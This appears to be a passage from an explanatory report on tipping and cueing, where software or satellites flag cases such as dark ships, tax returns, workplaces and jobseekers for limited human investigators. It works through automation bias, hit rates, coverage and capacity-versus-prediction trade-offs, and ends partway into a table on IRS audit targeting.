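# Tipping and cueing: machines that select cases for scarce human investigators

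## What does tipping and cueing mean when the second sensor is a person?

Tipping and cueing divides work between two sensors. A cheap, coarse sensor scans a wide area and flags a place that may deserve attention (the tip). That signal directs a second sensor, which covers a small area in detail, to the same place (the cue). The term comes from satellite imaging and space surveillance, but the same arrangement is common elsewhere, often with a person as the second sensor. Software scans many cases, and a person with limited time examines some of them and decides what to do. In a tax office, for example, a program may score every return, and an inspector opens the few with the highest scores. Workplace and food inspectorates, child protection services, police forces, banks, cyber defence teams and nuclear safeguards inspectors work similarly.

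People who write about these human decisions seldom use the satellite term. They talk about triage, risk-based targeting, case selection or alert prioritisation, depending on the field.

### Radar first, then a camera

Larger ships must carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity, position, speed and course over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Some crews switch it off, for instance to smuggle or fish illegally. *xView3-SAR* (2022), which presents radar images for training ship-detection software, calls vessels "dark" if they do not broadcast and so escape conventional monitoring.

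*The Ability of a Small Satellite Constellation to Tip and Cue* (2012) proposes using three kinds of satellite to find ships that are not broadcasting AIS signals. The first receives AIS broadcasts, which identify ships. The second flies in tandem with it and carries synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud and detects ships whether or not they broadcast. Software matches the radar echoes to the broadcasts. The positions of the unmatched ships are the tips, which cue the third, a large optical satellite, to take detailed pictures. These go with the merged radar and AIS data to an operations centre, where people choose a response.

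Tipping and cueing uses two sensors because neither could do the whole job alone. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), its Sentinel-1 radar satellites image a strip 250 kilometres wide in one common mode, at a resolution of 5 by 20 metres. The Pléiades Neo optical satellites photograph strips only 14 kilometres wide, according to SpaceNews' *Geospatial intelligence* (2025). But a ship in a medium-resolution radar image is only a few bright pixels. Skylight, a maritime monitoring service, warns on its help page *Satellite Radar* that radar images at the usual resolutions do not give a vessel's length to within ten metres or so, and that debris occasionally produces a false detection. According to ESA's *Ship detection*, sharp optical images can show ships of 5 to 10 metres and distinguish their types, but only in daylight and under clear skies.

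An unmatched echo is also weak evidence of wrongdoing, because many small boats have no duty to carry a transponder. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) therefore adds a step in which software estimates the vessel's class and gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) from the radar image, to establish whether its transponder should be on. A missing broadcast counts as suspicious only if the vessel should have been transmitting.

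Weissman, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*, write the whole procedure down formally. Their software predicts a ship's position from its recent track and measures the error φ of that prediction. If φ exceeds a threshold θ, the ship becomes a tip, with a place, a time and a priority score s between 0 and 1:

s = α(1 − θ/φ) + (1 − α) / (1 + log(1 + Δ))

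The first part rises with the size of the anomaly: an error of twice the threshold gives 0.5 before weighting, and four times the threshold gives 0.75. The second part is urgency. Δ is the number of hours that forecasts for that kind of ship stay reliable, so a ship that is predictable for longer can wait. The operator uses α to weight the two parts. Each tip then produces one or more cues, which are candidate imaging tasks. A cue's value is the score multiplied by a factor that changes with time, for example one that decays as the forecast ages. A scheduler picks the set of tasks with the highest total value that the satellites can carry out, given their orbits, their sensors and the minimum interval between two pictures. An anomaly that passes the threshold therefore becomes a tip with a priority set by its score, but it may still get no picture if the satellites have no opportunities left.

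That last limit is severe in practice. In November 2022 Skylight ran a month-long trial with the satellite company Maxar, focusing on meetings at sea between ships that were both broadcasting, since such meetings may involve a transfer of cargo or fuel. The software generated 230 tips. About 34% became cues to a satellite, and about 13% of the 230, roughly thirty, produced a picture of the activity. Each success cost $12,000 on average, compared with the $30,000 that a Seychelles official had quoted for a three-hour air patrol.

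Even a good image was not enough to settle a case. One image showed a possible transfer of oil between two ships in the waters of Côte d'Ivoire, where such transfers are illegal outside certain zones and without prior authorisation. The image could not show whether the ships had permission, so the navy had to ask the transport ministry.

### Putting an investigator in the second place

The Marshall Islands, which has to watch more than two million square kilometres of sea, has used satellites to help decide where to send enforcement officials. In *Marshall Islands' "Operation Nightwatch" strengthens maritime sovereignty*, the satellite company Vantor describes how radar scans cued its optical satellites, and how the resulting intelligence directed a patrol aircraft with officials aboard. The system detected 43 vessels, and the campaign produced six high-priority targets. Vantor, which has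 a commercial interest in the results, reports an average of four hours from first detection to a check from the air. SpaceNews' *As satellite imagery evolves, its role in operations comes into view* (2026) gives five hours for verification, in a twelve-day campaign. Officials still had to establish whether any of the ships were breaking the law.

A tax office can use the same arrangement, with a program as the wide sensor and an inspector as the narrow one. The program goes through every return at almost no cost per case, but it has only the figures on the form and perhaps some records from banks and employers. The inspector can ask for invoices, visit the premises and question the owner, but each case takes her days. She is the *investigator*, which here means anyone who examines a flagged case and decides it, whatever their job title. The *tip* is the program's output that singles out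 a return without deciding anything about it, and the *cue* is the step that passes the return to her so that she can gather further evidence. *Capacity* is the number of cases, or hours of work, that she and her colleagues can manage in a period. As with the satellites, it limits how many tips they can follow up.

To be worth having, a human second stage must collect new evidence of a different kind, as the optical satellite does. The satellite takes its own image rather than re-reading the radar image, so it can show that the radar was wrong. An inspector who looks only at the program's score and the figures behind it has much less evidence for correcting the program.

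The analogy fails in two respects. A camera takes the same picture whether the tip behind it scored 0.3 or 0.9. An inspector reads the tip first, and it can affect how she interprets everything she reads afterwards. A missing invoice can look like carelessness in an ordinary file but like concealment in a file marked "high risk". The tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other evidence is called *automation bias*. Anyone who designs a tipping system for human investigators needs to account for it.

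The other difference is the effect on the target. A satellite can photograph a ship without the crew noticing or being affected, so a false tip only wastes a picture. An audit takes up a shopkeeper's time and money, and a visit from child protection can frighten a family badly, even when the investigator concludes that nothing was wrong. A false tip to an inspector therefore does some harm to a person before anyone has decided anything. The people under investigation also have rights, including the right to an explanation and to contest the result, and it matters legally how far a machine made the decision about them.

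### What the investigator receives

The simplest tip is a yes-or-no flag on a case. It depends on a threshold, as in the formula of Weissman and colleagues, though the investigator may never see the number. A score shows how suspicious the case is, either as a number or as a band such as "high". A ranked list has no fixed threshold. Investigators start at the top and work down until their time runs out, so their capacity determines how many cases they open. A written summary also gives reasons, and language models have made such summaries easy to produce.

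Some investigators want several of these at once. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve criminal investigators in a British agency about a tool then in development. Participants asked for a summary report that would justify each output and point to the key elements to revisit. It could include a confidence score, either as a number from 0 to 1 or in the graded phrases that intelligence analysts use, from "remote chance" to "almost certain". One participant wanted the tool to flag uncertain outputs. Participants also insisted that a person should check the output and make the final decision, and the design that followed gives investigators that role. The researchers relied on notes because they could not record the interviews. The interviews are good evidence of what these investigators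 ask for, but they don't establish how the same people would treat a confidently worded summary at the end of a long shift.

Tips differ in how much information they give the investigator before she starts reading. A bare flag points her to a file and leaves her to interpret it. A summary saves her hours of searching but also gives her an interpretation, which she must be willing to abandon if the documents don't support it.

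### Which part of the work the machine takes over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) supply the standard vocabulary for this question. They divide the functions that a designer can automate into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each class has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can be highly automated in one and fully manual in another. They also observe that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". This is a problem when an inspector reads the score before examining the case, because the score can change how they examine it.

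On this scheme, a tipping system automates most of the first two functions by collecting and analysing the data on every case. The third function, selecting a decision, happens twice. The machine largely decides whether to open a case, and the investigator decides what to conclude about it after acquiring and analysing more information by hand. An agency's description of its program as "only advisory" is therefore accurate only for the conclusion, unless its staff also choose cases by other means.

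Other ways of combining people and machines divide the same functions differently.

| Arrangement | Cases that a person examines | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | None | The machine decides them |
| Advice on every case | All | There is no rest |
| Learning to defer | Those on which the person is likely to do better than the machine | The machine decides them |
| Tipping and cueing | Those that look most likely to be of the kind sought | Nobody examines them |

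Under full automation, a program that found a discrepancy in a tax return would issue the corrected bill itself. In a court where the judge receives a risk score for each defendant, a program advises on every case. The judge hears all of them anyway, so the score may influence the ruling but does not select who comes before the court.

Learning to defer is easier to confuse with tipping, since in both a machine passes some cases to a person and keeps others. In this machine-learning method, developers train a program to decide a case itself or hand it to a human expert when the expert is more likely to get it right. A program that reads medical scans would report the clear ones, healthy or diseased, and send the ambiguous ones to a radiologist. A tax inspector who works from tips instead receives the suspicious cases, including those that look most blatant, because the office wants a person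 to establish the facts before it acts against anyone.

The cases that the program does not pass to a person differ too. A scan that the program keeps receives a diagnosis, but the tax office accepts an unflagged return as filed, without making a finding. For the taxpayer, this may have the same effect as a decision in her favour, but nobody has established that the return is correct.

### Counting hits and misses

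Suppose 10,000 returns come in and 200 of them seriously understate income. Those 200 are the *real* cases, the kind the office is looking for, and their 2% share of the total is the *base rate*. The office can audit 300 returns, and its program flags 300, of which 90 are real. The *hit rate*, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 30%; machine-learning engineers call it precision. *Coverage*, the share of all real cases that the program flags, is 90 out of 200, or 45%; engineers call it recall. The other 110 real cases are among the 9,700 unflagged returns.

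Increasing coverage usually lowers the hit rate and makes more work for investigators. The police tool that Nowack and colleagues describe favours coverage by running several models for the same kind of crime to avoid missing positive cases. One of the investigators had already complained that an earlier tool produced many false positives.

If the auditors judge correctly, 210 of their 300 audits end in *dismissal*, meaning that they close the case as unfounded. A real office would know about the 90 confirmed cases and the 210 dismissals but not the 110 cases the program missed, because it learns the truth only about returns it investigates. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*. One remedy is a *random slice*, a share of the audits that the office draws by lot regardless of the program's score. The office can use it to estimate how many cases the program misses.

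None of these figures shows who decided. An office could report a hit rate of 30% or 90% whether its auditors weigh every document or sign whatever the program sends them. A tip is *genuinely advisory* when it determines who is examined, and a person decides what follows by weighing evidence. This working definition, which is not a legal test, requires that the investigator can obtain evidence beyond the tip, has time to weigh it, and is free to dismiss the case.

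Suppose two auditors each receive a tax return with a score of 0.92. The first asks for bank statements, finds that the unexplained income was an inheritance, and closes the file. The second writes to the taxpayer, gets no answer within the month, and issues a penalty. A missing reply, like a silent transponder, may have an innocent cause, and the second auditor would hardly have treated it as proof without the score. He therefore used the tip as evidence, although he did take a step of his own and his office can truthfully say that a person made the decision.

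## How much can tips add when the number of investigations is fixed?

Suppose the tax office from the earlier example finds money for 500 audits a year instead of 300. It still receives 10,000 returns, of which 200 are real cases. If the staff chose 500 returns at random, they could expect to open about 10 real cases. If they instead audit the 500 returns with the highest scores, and the program's coverage at 500 audits is 60%, they open 120. The hit rate is then 24%, twelve times the base rate of 2%.

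Audits further down the list find real cases less often. The first 300 audits find 90 real cases, a hit rate of 30%. The next 200 find only 30 more, a rate of 15%, because the program has already put the most suspicious returns at the top. Even a perfect ranking could find at most 200 real cases, twenty times as many as the lottery.

### What investigators can correct, and what they cannot

Suppose the investigators recognise 90% of the real cases they examine and wrongly confirm 5% of the others. Over the year, they confirm 108 cases correctly and 19 wrongly, and dismiss 361 returns correctly and 12 wrongly.

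Investigators cannot raise coverage above the program's 60%. The program sends them only 120 of the 200 real cases, so they would miss the other 80 even if they made no mistakes. Combined coverage is the product of the two stages' rates, 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. The office can find many more evaders only by improving the ranking or opening more returns.

Selection also affects how reliable the findings are. If the same investigators worked just as carefully on 500 returns chosen at random, they would confirm 9 real cases and about 25 false ones. Nearly three-quarters of their findings would be wrong, because 490 of the 500 taxpayers would be honest. With the program's list, 85% of their findings are right.

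Suppose the tip sways the investigators, so they wrongly confirm 20% of the honest returns instead of 5%. They still make 108 correct findings, but the wrong ones rise from 19 to 76, so only 59% of their findings are correct.

| How the office handles 500 returns | Real cases examined | Right findings | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, careful investigators | 10 | 9 | about 25 |
| Tips, careful investigators | 120 | 108 | 19 |
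| Tips, investigators whom the tip sways | 120 | 108 | 76 |
| Tips, investigators who confirm everything | 120 | 120 | 380 |

Careful and swayed investigators differ in how often they wrongly judge honest taxpayers to be evaders. An office that counted only the evaders it caught would not see this difference, and would prefer investigators who confirm everything.

### Why the second look has to be independent

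The figures of 108 and 19 come from combining two pieces of evidence, the program's flag and the investigator's confirmation. The odds that a return is a real case start at 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The program flags 60% of the real cases and only 3.9% of the others (380 of 9,800), so a flag multiplies the odds by about 15. Careful investigators confirm 90% of real cases and 5% of the others, so their confirmation multiplies the odds by a further 18, compared with only 4.5 for swayed investigators.

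Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the honest returns that the program flags are no more likely to mislead an investigator than other honest returns. That is doubtful, since the program flagged those 380 returns for features that resemble evasion, such as unusually high expenses for the trade. An investigator who looks at the same expenses will notice the same oddity, so her 5% error rate on ordinary files may not hold for these.

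Hiding the score from her would not prevent this, because the figures that caused the program's error could still mislead her. Only new evidence, such as the receipts behind the expenses, guards against it.

Elvers and ElRif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested the effect of information shared between a person and an alarm. Participants worked with an automatic alarm to watch a system for abnormal states while doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The person and the alarm monitored information that was independent, partly independent or dependent. The more their information overlapped, the worse the pair were at telling abnormal states from normal ones.

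### Lessons from alarms and their monitors

Engineers and psychologists studied this division of work long before anyone applied it to tax returns. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the "alerted monitor", a person who supervises a process with the help of an automatic alarm. Their examples were automated factories, airliner flight decks and power plant control rooms. They used signal detection theory, which describes any detector, human or machine, by its *sensitivity* (how well it separates real cases from others) and its *threshold* (how much evidence it requires before it raises an alarm).

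The usual measure of sensitivity is d′:

d′ = z(share of real cases flagged) − z(share of other cases flagged)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A detector that guesses has a d′ of 0. The tax program's d′ is about 2.0. The careful investigators' d′ is about 2.9, but it falls to about 2.1 when they are swayed.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the most that a person can gain from an alarm that only says yes or no. They assumed that the two have uncorrelated information and that the person combines it perfectly. If both have a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. An alarm with a d′ of 0.5 raises the same person only to about 1.08. If the alarm has a d′ of 2, the pair reach about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. A good approximation, with H for the person's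 sensitivity and A for the alarm's, is:

d′ of the pair ≈ √(H² + A² − 0.3HA)

These small gains are the upper limit. The pair's performance falls towards that of the alarm alone if the person relies on it too heavily, and towards her own if she pays it too little attention. When one of the two is much better than the other, misjudging slightly how far to trust the alarm can leave the pair worse than the better one alone.

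The human in Meyer and Kuchar's model judges every case, whether or not the alarm sounds, but a tax investigator in a tipping system sees only the returns the program flags, because she has no time for the rest. If investigators could audit all 10,000 returns without help, they would find 180 real cases and wrongly confirm 490 others, at their usual d′ of 2.9. Program and investigators together have a d′ of about 3.0, only slightly higher. The program mainly saves labour, since it lets the office find 108 of those 180 cases with a twentieth of the work.

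### Some influence is rational

An ideal investigator would give the tip some weight. A flagged return is much more likely to be real than an ordinary one, so she needs less further evidence to be equally certain. In Meyer and Kuchar's formula, the evidence required for a positive finding is proportional to the odds against the case, which the flag cuts from 49:1 to about 3:1.

Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 that people use two thresholds, a lower one after an alarm and a higher one when there is no alarm. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this a "sluggish contingent cutoff" strategy because people move the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. If so, people rely too little on the machine, which is the opposite of automation bias.

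The two findings are compatible, because investigators can require less evidence without looking less carefully. If they only lowered their threshold and their d′ stayed at 2.9, they would also catch more of the real cases. When they wrongly confirmed 20% of honest returns, they would recognise about 98% of the real cases, or 118 instead of 108. Ten more evaders is a small gain for 57 more wrong findings. The swayed investigators in the example don't get even that gain, because the tip has made them worse at telling evaders' returns from honest ones.

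Meyer and Kuchar describe an early experiment in which participants listened for a sound with the help of a visual cue. They generally gave the cue too little weight, but when it was highly reliable they seemed to listen less, even though the sound was still easier to detect than the cue was to interpret. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that, in a laboratory search for rare cancers, sensitivity was lower with wrong computer prompts than with none.

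*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) concludes from a simple probability analysis that considering an aid's advice case by case helps only users who can recognise when the aid, or their own unaided judgement, is likely to be wrong. Others would do better to accept the advice routinely or to ignore it. By that reasoning, an auditor who gathers no new evidence may spend time on a review but correct few errors.

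### A better ranking has to be better at the top

An office that wants to find more of the 200 evaders can improve the program or pay for more audits. Developers often measure a program by its *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen evader above a randomly chosen non-evader. The AUC can be a poor guide to improvement here because it depends on the whole list, and an office with 500 audits uses only the top 5%.

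Suppose program A places 120 real cases in the top 500 and scatters the remaining 80 at random through the other 9,500 returns. Program B places only 100 in the top 500 but scatters the other 100 through the next 1,500. B has an AUC of about 0.93 and A only 0.78, yet an office that audits the top 500 finds 20 more real cases with A. If the office could do 2,000 audits, B would be the better choice.

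The same reversal can occur with real medical data. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied programs that prompt people to seek a service, or staff to provide it, when there are not enough places for everyone. They ran a simulation using data from eight New York hospitals' warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Up to 22.8% more patients who needed care could receive it with a model whose AUC was 0.806 than with one whose AUC was 0.826. They propose an alternative measure that counts only the thresholds an organisation would use, given its capacity and how people respond to the prompts.

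### The prediction-access ratio

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, introduced the *prediction-access ratio*, which can be used to compare adding investigators with improving rankings. This is the gain from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. If the ratio is 3, the extra capacity does three times as much good as the better prediction, so it is worth buying if it costs less than three times as much.

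Perdomo first considered programmes that hand out something useful, such as tutoring or vaccines. In his simplest model, the benefit to each person follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The programme can serve a share α of the population, and γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit. For α below one half, the total benefit per head of population is:

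αμ + γσ · φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ⁻¹ gives the point on it that corresponds to a given share. The term αμ is what the programme would achieve by choosing people at random, and the rest is what prediction adds. When α is small, the part that prediction adds is roughly proportional to α, because a better ranking only changes who gets one of the few places. An extra place has no such handicap, since it benefits a whole additional person.

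For equal small steps in α and γ, the ratio is therefore roughly γ/α. If a programme can serve 1% of the population and its predictions explain 4% of the variation in benefit (so γ is 0.2), a small increase in α is about twenty times as effective as an equal increase in γ. Perdomo proves this estimate to within a factor of four, provided that capacity stays below 5% after the expansion and the average benefit is positive. A large average benefit raises the ratio further.

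### Finding the people most in need

A tipping system looks for particular cases, so its natural measure of success is the share of them that it finds. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapted the ratio to that aim. In their model, an agency wants to find the fraction β of the population with the worst outcomes, such as the lowest incomes, and can screen a fraction α. It screens the people with the worst predicted outcomes. If outcomes and prediction errors follow normal distributions, and the errors are independent of the predictions, the share of the target group that it finds is:

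V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β

Φ⁻¹(α) is the cut-off for the predictions and Φ⁻¹(β) is the cut-off for the true outcomes, both in standard deviations. Φ₂ is the share of the population below both cut-offs when predictions and outcomes have a correlation of ρ. Dividing Φ₂ by β gives V, the share of the target group that the agency finds, which this report calls coverage. The square of ρ is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. V equals α when R² is 0, because the agency is then choosing at random, and rises to 1 when R² is 1, if the agency has the capacity to investigate everyone in the target group.

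Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues illustrate the model with an R² of 0.25 and with capacity and the target group each equal to 20% of the population. The formula gives coverage of about 44%. The agency could raise its capacity by 20 percentage points or its R² by 0.2. The results below are for a population of 10,000, with 2,000 people in the target group.

| | Share found | People found | Others screened |
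|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 44% | 870 | 1,130 |
| Capacity raised to 40% | 69% | 1,380 | 2,620 |
| R² raised to 0.45 | 54% | 1,090 | 910 |

Doubling the number of screenings adds about 25 percentage points and better prediction adds about 11, a ratio of roughly 2.4. The agency should therefore hire more staff unless doubling screenings costs more than 2.4 times as much as improving prediction.

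Three results describe how the ratio behaves more generally. One concerns agencies with very little capacity. For any R² strictly between 0 and 1 and any target group of up to half the population, there is a level of capacity below which the ratio is at least:

(Δα / ΔR²) · √(R²(1 − R²)) · (5.1 · α · Φ⁻¹(1 − α))^(−1/(1−R²) + o(1))

Δα and ΔR² are the sizes of the two improvements, and o(1) is a correction that vanishes as α approaches zero. At an R² of 0.25 the main exponent is −4/3, so halving a very small capacity makes this minimum roughly two and a half times as large. The theorem gives no threshold for how small the capacity must be, so an agency still has to calculate the ratio from its own figures.

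Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction "a first and last-mile effort" because better prediction has its greatest effect when R² is close to 0, or when R² is close to 1 and capacity equals the size of the target group. In both cases, the ratio for very small improvements falls towards zero as R² approaches the limit. For example, if capacity and the target group are both at 20%, an agency that chooses at random finds 20% of the people it wants. Raising R² from 0 to 0.01 increases that to about 24%, while adding one percentage point of capacity increases it only to 21%.

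Between those extremes, adding capacity usually helps more than improving prediction. For equal and very small steps in R² and capacity, the ratio is at least 1 if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and capacity is no larger than the target group. It is also at least 1 if R² is between 0.2 and 0.5, the target group is at least 15% of the population, and capacity is at most 50%.

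The tax office meets neither set of conditions, because its target group is only 2% and its capacity is 5%. The formula for V still applies if the assumptions about normal distributions hold. An R² of a little under 0.6 then gives coverage of 60%, and also gives close to the earlier coverage of 45% for 300 audits. Adding five points of capacity, to reach 1,000 audits, would raise coverage to about 78%, while adding 0.05 to R² would raise it only to about 65%. Capacity again adds more coverage than an equal increase in R², but here the increase means doubling the number of auditors.

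An R² of nearly 0.6 is also optimistic. With an R² of 0.15, the formula gives coverage of only about 22% for 500 audits. The office would open around 44 real cases, which is still more than four times as many as a lottery would.

### Jobseekers in Germany

The figure of 0.15 comes from Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' test on German labour market records. They trained a model to predict how long newly registered jobseekers would stay unemployed from their employment history, benefits, last job and demographic details. The data covered 274,515 people and 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. The researchers used the early years for training and tested the model on people who became unemployed in 2015.

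About 15% of the unemployment periods lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. With capacity to screen 10% of jobseekers, the model would have found 28% of these cases, and with 25% it would have found 56%. To find at least 75%, an employment office would have to screen around 40% of all jobseekers, about 25 percentage points more than the share in the target group. Some 70% of the people it screened would not have become long-term unemployed.

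The researchers then compared ten more points of capacity with an increase of 0.1 in R². The extra capacity helped more for the model they had trained, even at fairly high levels of screening. This is useful support for the theory because the data did not follow normal distributions. However, the comparison was a simulation, and it represented better prediction by shrinking all the model's errors in the same proportion. A new source of data might improve predictions for some groups of people and not others.

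Another test used a decision tree with only four levels of questions, which fits on one sheet of paper. The tree reduced the share found by 1% to 8%. An office could make up the difference with some additional screening, and its caseworkers would have a rule they could understand.

The employment office's records show how long everyone stayed unemployed, whether or not anyone offered them help, so researchers can measure R² for the whole population. Most investigating agencies have selective labels, meaning they learn the outcomes only of cases they investigate. A tax office, for example, would have to audit a random sample of returns to calculate its ratio this way.

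### When a false tip has a cost

In the model, only the people in the target group whom the agency finds count toward the result, and screening anyone else does no harm beyond using up capacity. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues justify this by saying that an offer of support does not harm a jobseeker who turns out not to need it. Perdomo likewise limits his earlier results to goods. He says they do not apply, for example, to invasive medical examinations, which can prevent disease but also cause harm through a misdiagnosis.

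Audits, inspections and child protection visits are closer to the medical examination. In the illustrated case with 10,000 people, doubling capacity finds about 510 more members of the target group but also screens about 1,490 more people outside it. Improving prediction finds about 215 more members and spares about 215 people an unnecessary screening. Improving prediction is the better choice if one needless investigation does more than about a sixth as much harm as one correct discovery does good, even before the agency considers what either option would cost.

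The model also treats every screening result as correct, but real investigators miss some cases and wrongly confirm others. At the error rates of the careful tax investigators, the 1,490 extra screenings would produce about 75 more wrong findings. If the tip swayed the investigators as in the earlier example, the screenings would produce about 300. Extra capacity is therefore worth less to an agency whose investigators tend to accept the program's tips.

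Costs can also change the answer. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a hypothetical cash programme for poor households in Ethiopia, using survey data on 4,694 households. A short survey to assess a household's poverty costs about $13, and a payment costs $100. At the margin, paying more households reached far more poor people than surveying more households did. But a payment costs almost eight times as much as a survey. For a programme that had surveyed 20% of households and paid 5%, the higher cost of payments cancelled out their greater reach, so the existing division of spending was already efficient.

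That conclusion held only when success meant the number of poor households reached. When the researchers gave more weight to helping the very poorest, the same programme should have shifted money from payments to surveys. Similarly, a tax office may do best to hire auditors if it measures success by the number of evaders it finds. A computer program that can tell large evasions from small ones may be worth more if the office counts the tax owed.

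## What should put a case at the top of the list?

A tax office judged by how much tax it recovers needs to rank cases differently from one judged by how many evaders it catches, because the most likely errors may be small. The ranking also depends on how long each case takes.

One common rule ranks cases by expected benefit per hour:

priority = p × v / h

Suppose an investigator has three cases. For each case, p is the probability that it is real, v is the value of establishing that it is real, and h is the number of hours it needs.

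| Case | Probability | Value if real | Hours | Expected value | Expected value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1,000 | 2 | 600 | 300 |
| B | 0.2 | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 | 400 |
| C | 0.4 | 2,000 | 1 | 800 | 800 |

The order by probability is A, C, B. The order by benefit per hour is C, B, A, so the case most likely to be real drops from first to last. If she has six hours and follows the probabilities, she opens A and C, has too little time left for B, and gets an expected result of 1,400. If she follows benefit per hour, she opens C and B, and the expected result is 2,800.

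The rule can fail when cases don't fit the time available. With five hours she would start with C, find that B no longer fits, and finish with A, for a total of 1,400, when B alone would have been worth 2,000. An office with hundreds of cases can ignore this problem, because a few leftover hours make little difference to its total.

Accurate probabilities matter more under this rule. A program that overstates every probability can still rank cases correctly by likelihood, but multiplying by value magnifies its errors. If the true probability for B is 0.1, B is worth only 200 an hour and belongs behind A.

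The office may also want to subtract the harm of investigating someone who has done nothing wrong. If c is that harm, the priority becomes (pv − (1 − p)c) / h. With c at 2,000, investigating A or C would do more harm than good on average. B would be the only case worth opening, although it is the least likely to be real.

### Risk and the difference an inspection makes

The value v is harder to define when the purpose is prevention. An inspector's visit to a dangerous factory prevents injuries only if it makes the factory safer. Some moderately dangerous workplaces may change much more after a visit than some that are more dangerous.

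The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an OSHA programme that chose some of its targets at random. OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries each year and put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list. About 7,000 more went on a secondary list. A local office that could not inspect its whole primary list entered the number it could manage, and software picked that many at random. An office that finished the primary list did the same with the secondary one.

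The lottery let the researchers compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that OSHA had not drawn. They estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, gives a lower estimate. In the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance, an inspection prevented only 0.8 injuries, a reduction of 4%, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). That estimate is conservative because it does not adjust for comparison workplaces that OSHA inspected later. Preventing even 0.8 injuries would be worth about $43,000 at the researchers' estimate of the social cost of a serious injury, while an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400.

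The researchers then estimated what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections under other rules. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes their results.

| Workplaces that OSHA would inspect | Injuries averted, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Those with high injury rates two years earlier, partly by lot (the actual programme) | 1 |
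| Those with the most injuries in the past, averaged over four years | 1.9 times |
| Those with the most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Those where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, by estimate | 2.2 times |

The researchers estimated the effect of inspecting each workplace with a *causal forest*, a machine-learning method that compares inspected and uninspected workplaces that are similar in characteristics such as size, industry, past injuries and earlier complaints. The method worked because OSHA had chosen which workplaces to inspect by lottery. If inspectors had always chosen the most dangerous workplaces, the inspected ones would have had more injuries than others even if the inspections helped.

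In the study's online appendix, Johnson and colleagues report that their model of injuries without an inspection explained about 70% of the variation between uninspected workplaces. They could not check the estimated effects of inspections in the same way, because nobody can observe one workplace both with and without an inspection over the same period. Both rankings gave similar benefits for the 2007–2010 lists when they trained the models only on earlier lists, as OSHA would have had to do.

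The four-year average achieved about three-quarters of the gain from the best rule. Conversable Economist suggests that this is because injuries vary so much from year to year. A firm that has one bad accident in twenty years may top the list for that year, even though inspecting it would achieve little. Size probably contributed as well, because OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, while the predictive model counted injuries. If an inspection prevents the same percentage of injuries everywhere, it prevents more in a large workplace.

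Ranking by risk worked almost as well as ranking by the effect of an inspection, but that will not be true everywhere. *Making Clean Firms Cleaner* (Weber 2021) sets out conditions under which a regulator gets more for its money by targeting relatively clean firms than by targeting the dirtiest ones. This can happen if the dirtiest firms have a small share of the market. A modest improvement at a large, fairly clean power station may then prevent more pollution than a big improvement at a small, dirty one.

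A regulator can explain the four-year average to the firms it inspects more easily than it can explain a causal forest. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel acknowledge concerns about transparency and fairness but argue that agencies with tight budgets should still use such methods. They estimate that better targeting could have spared up to 16,000 workers an injury over the decade they examined.

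### Probable errors and large errors

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used models since the 1970s to help choose which tax returns to audit. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) tested how the choice of what to predict changes who gets audited. It used 71,900 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, which avoid the problem of selective labels. In the simulations, the IRS could audit 0.644% of taxpayers, its average rate in those years.

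Some of the models predicted the chance that a taxpayer had understated the tax due by more than $200, while others predicted the amount understated. The simplest used linear discriminant analysis, which gives each feature of a return a fixed weight and resembles the method the IRS has traditionally used. A *random forest* combines many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns.

| What the ranking used | Understated tax found per year | Hit rate | Cost of audits |
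|---|---|---|---|
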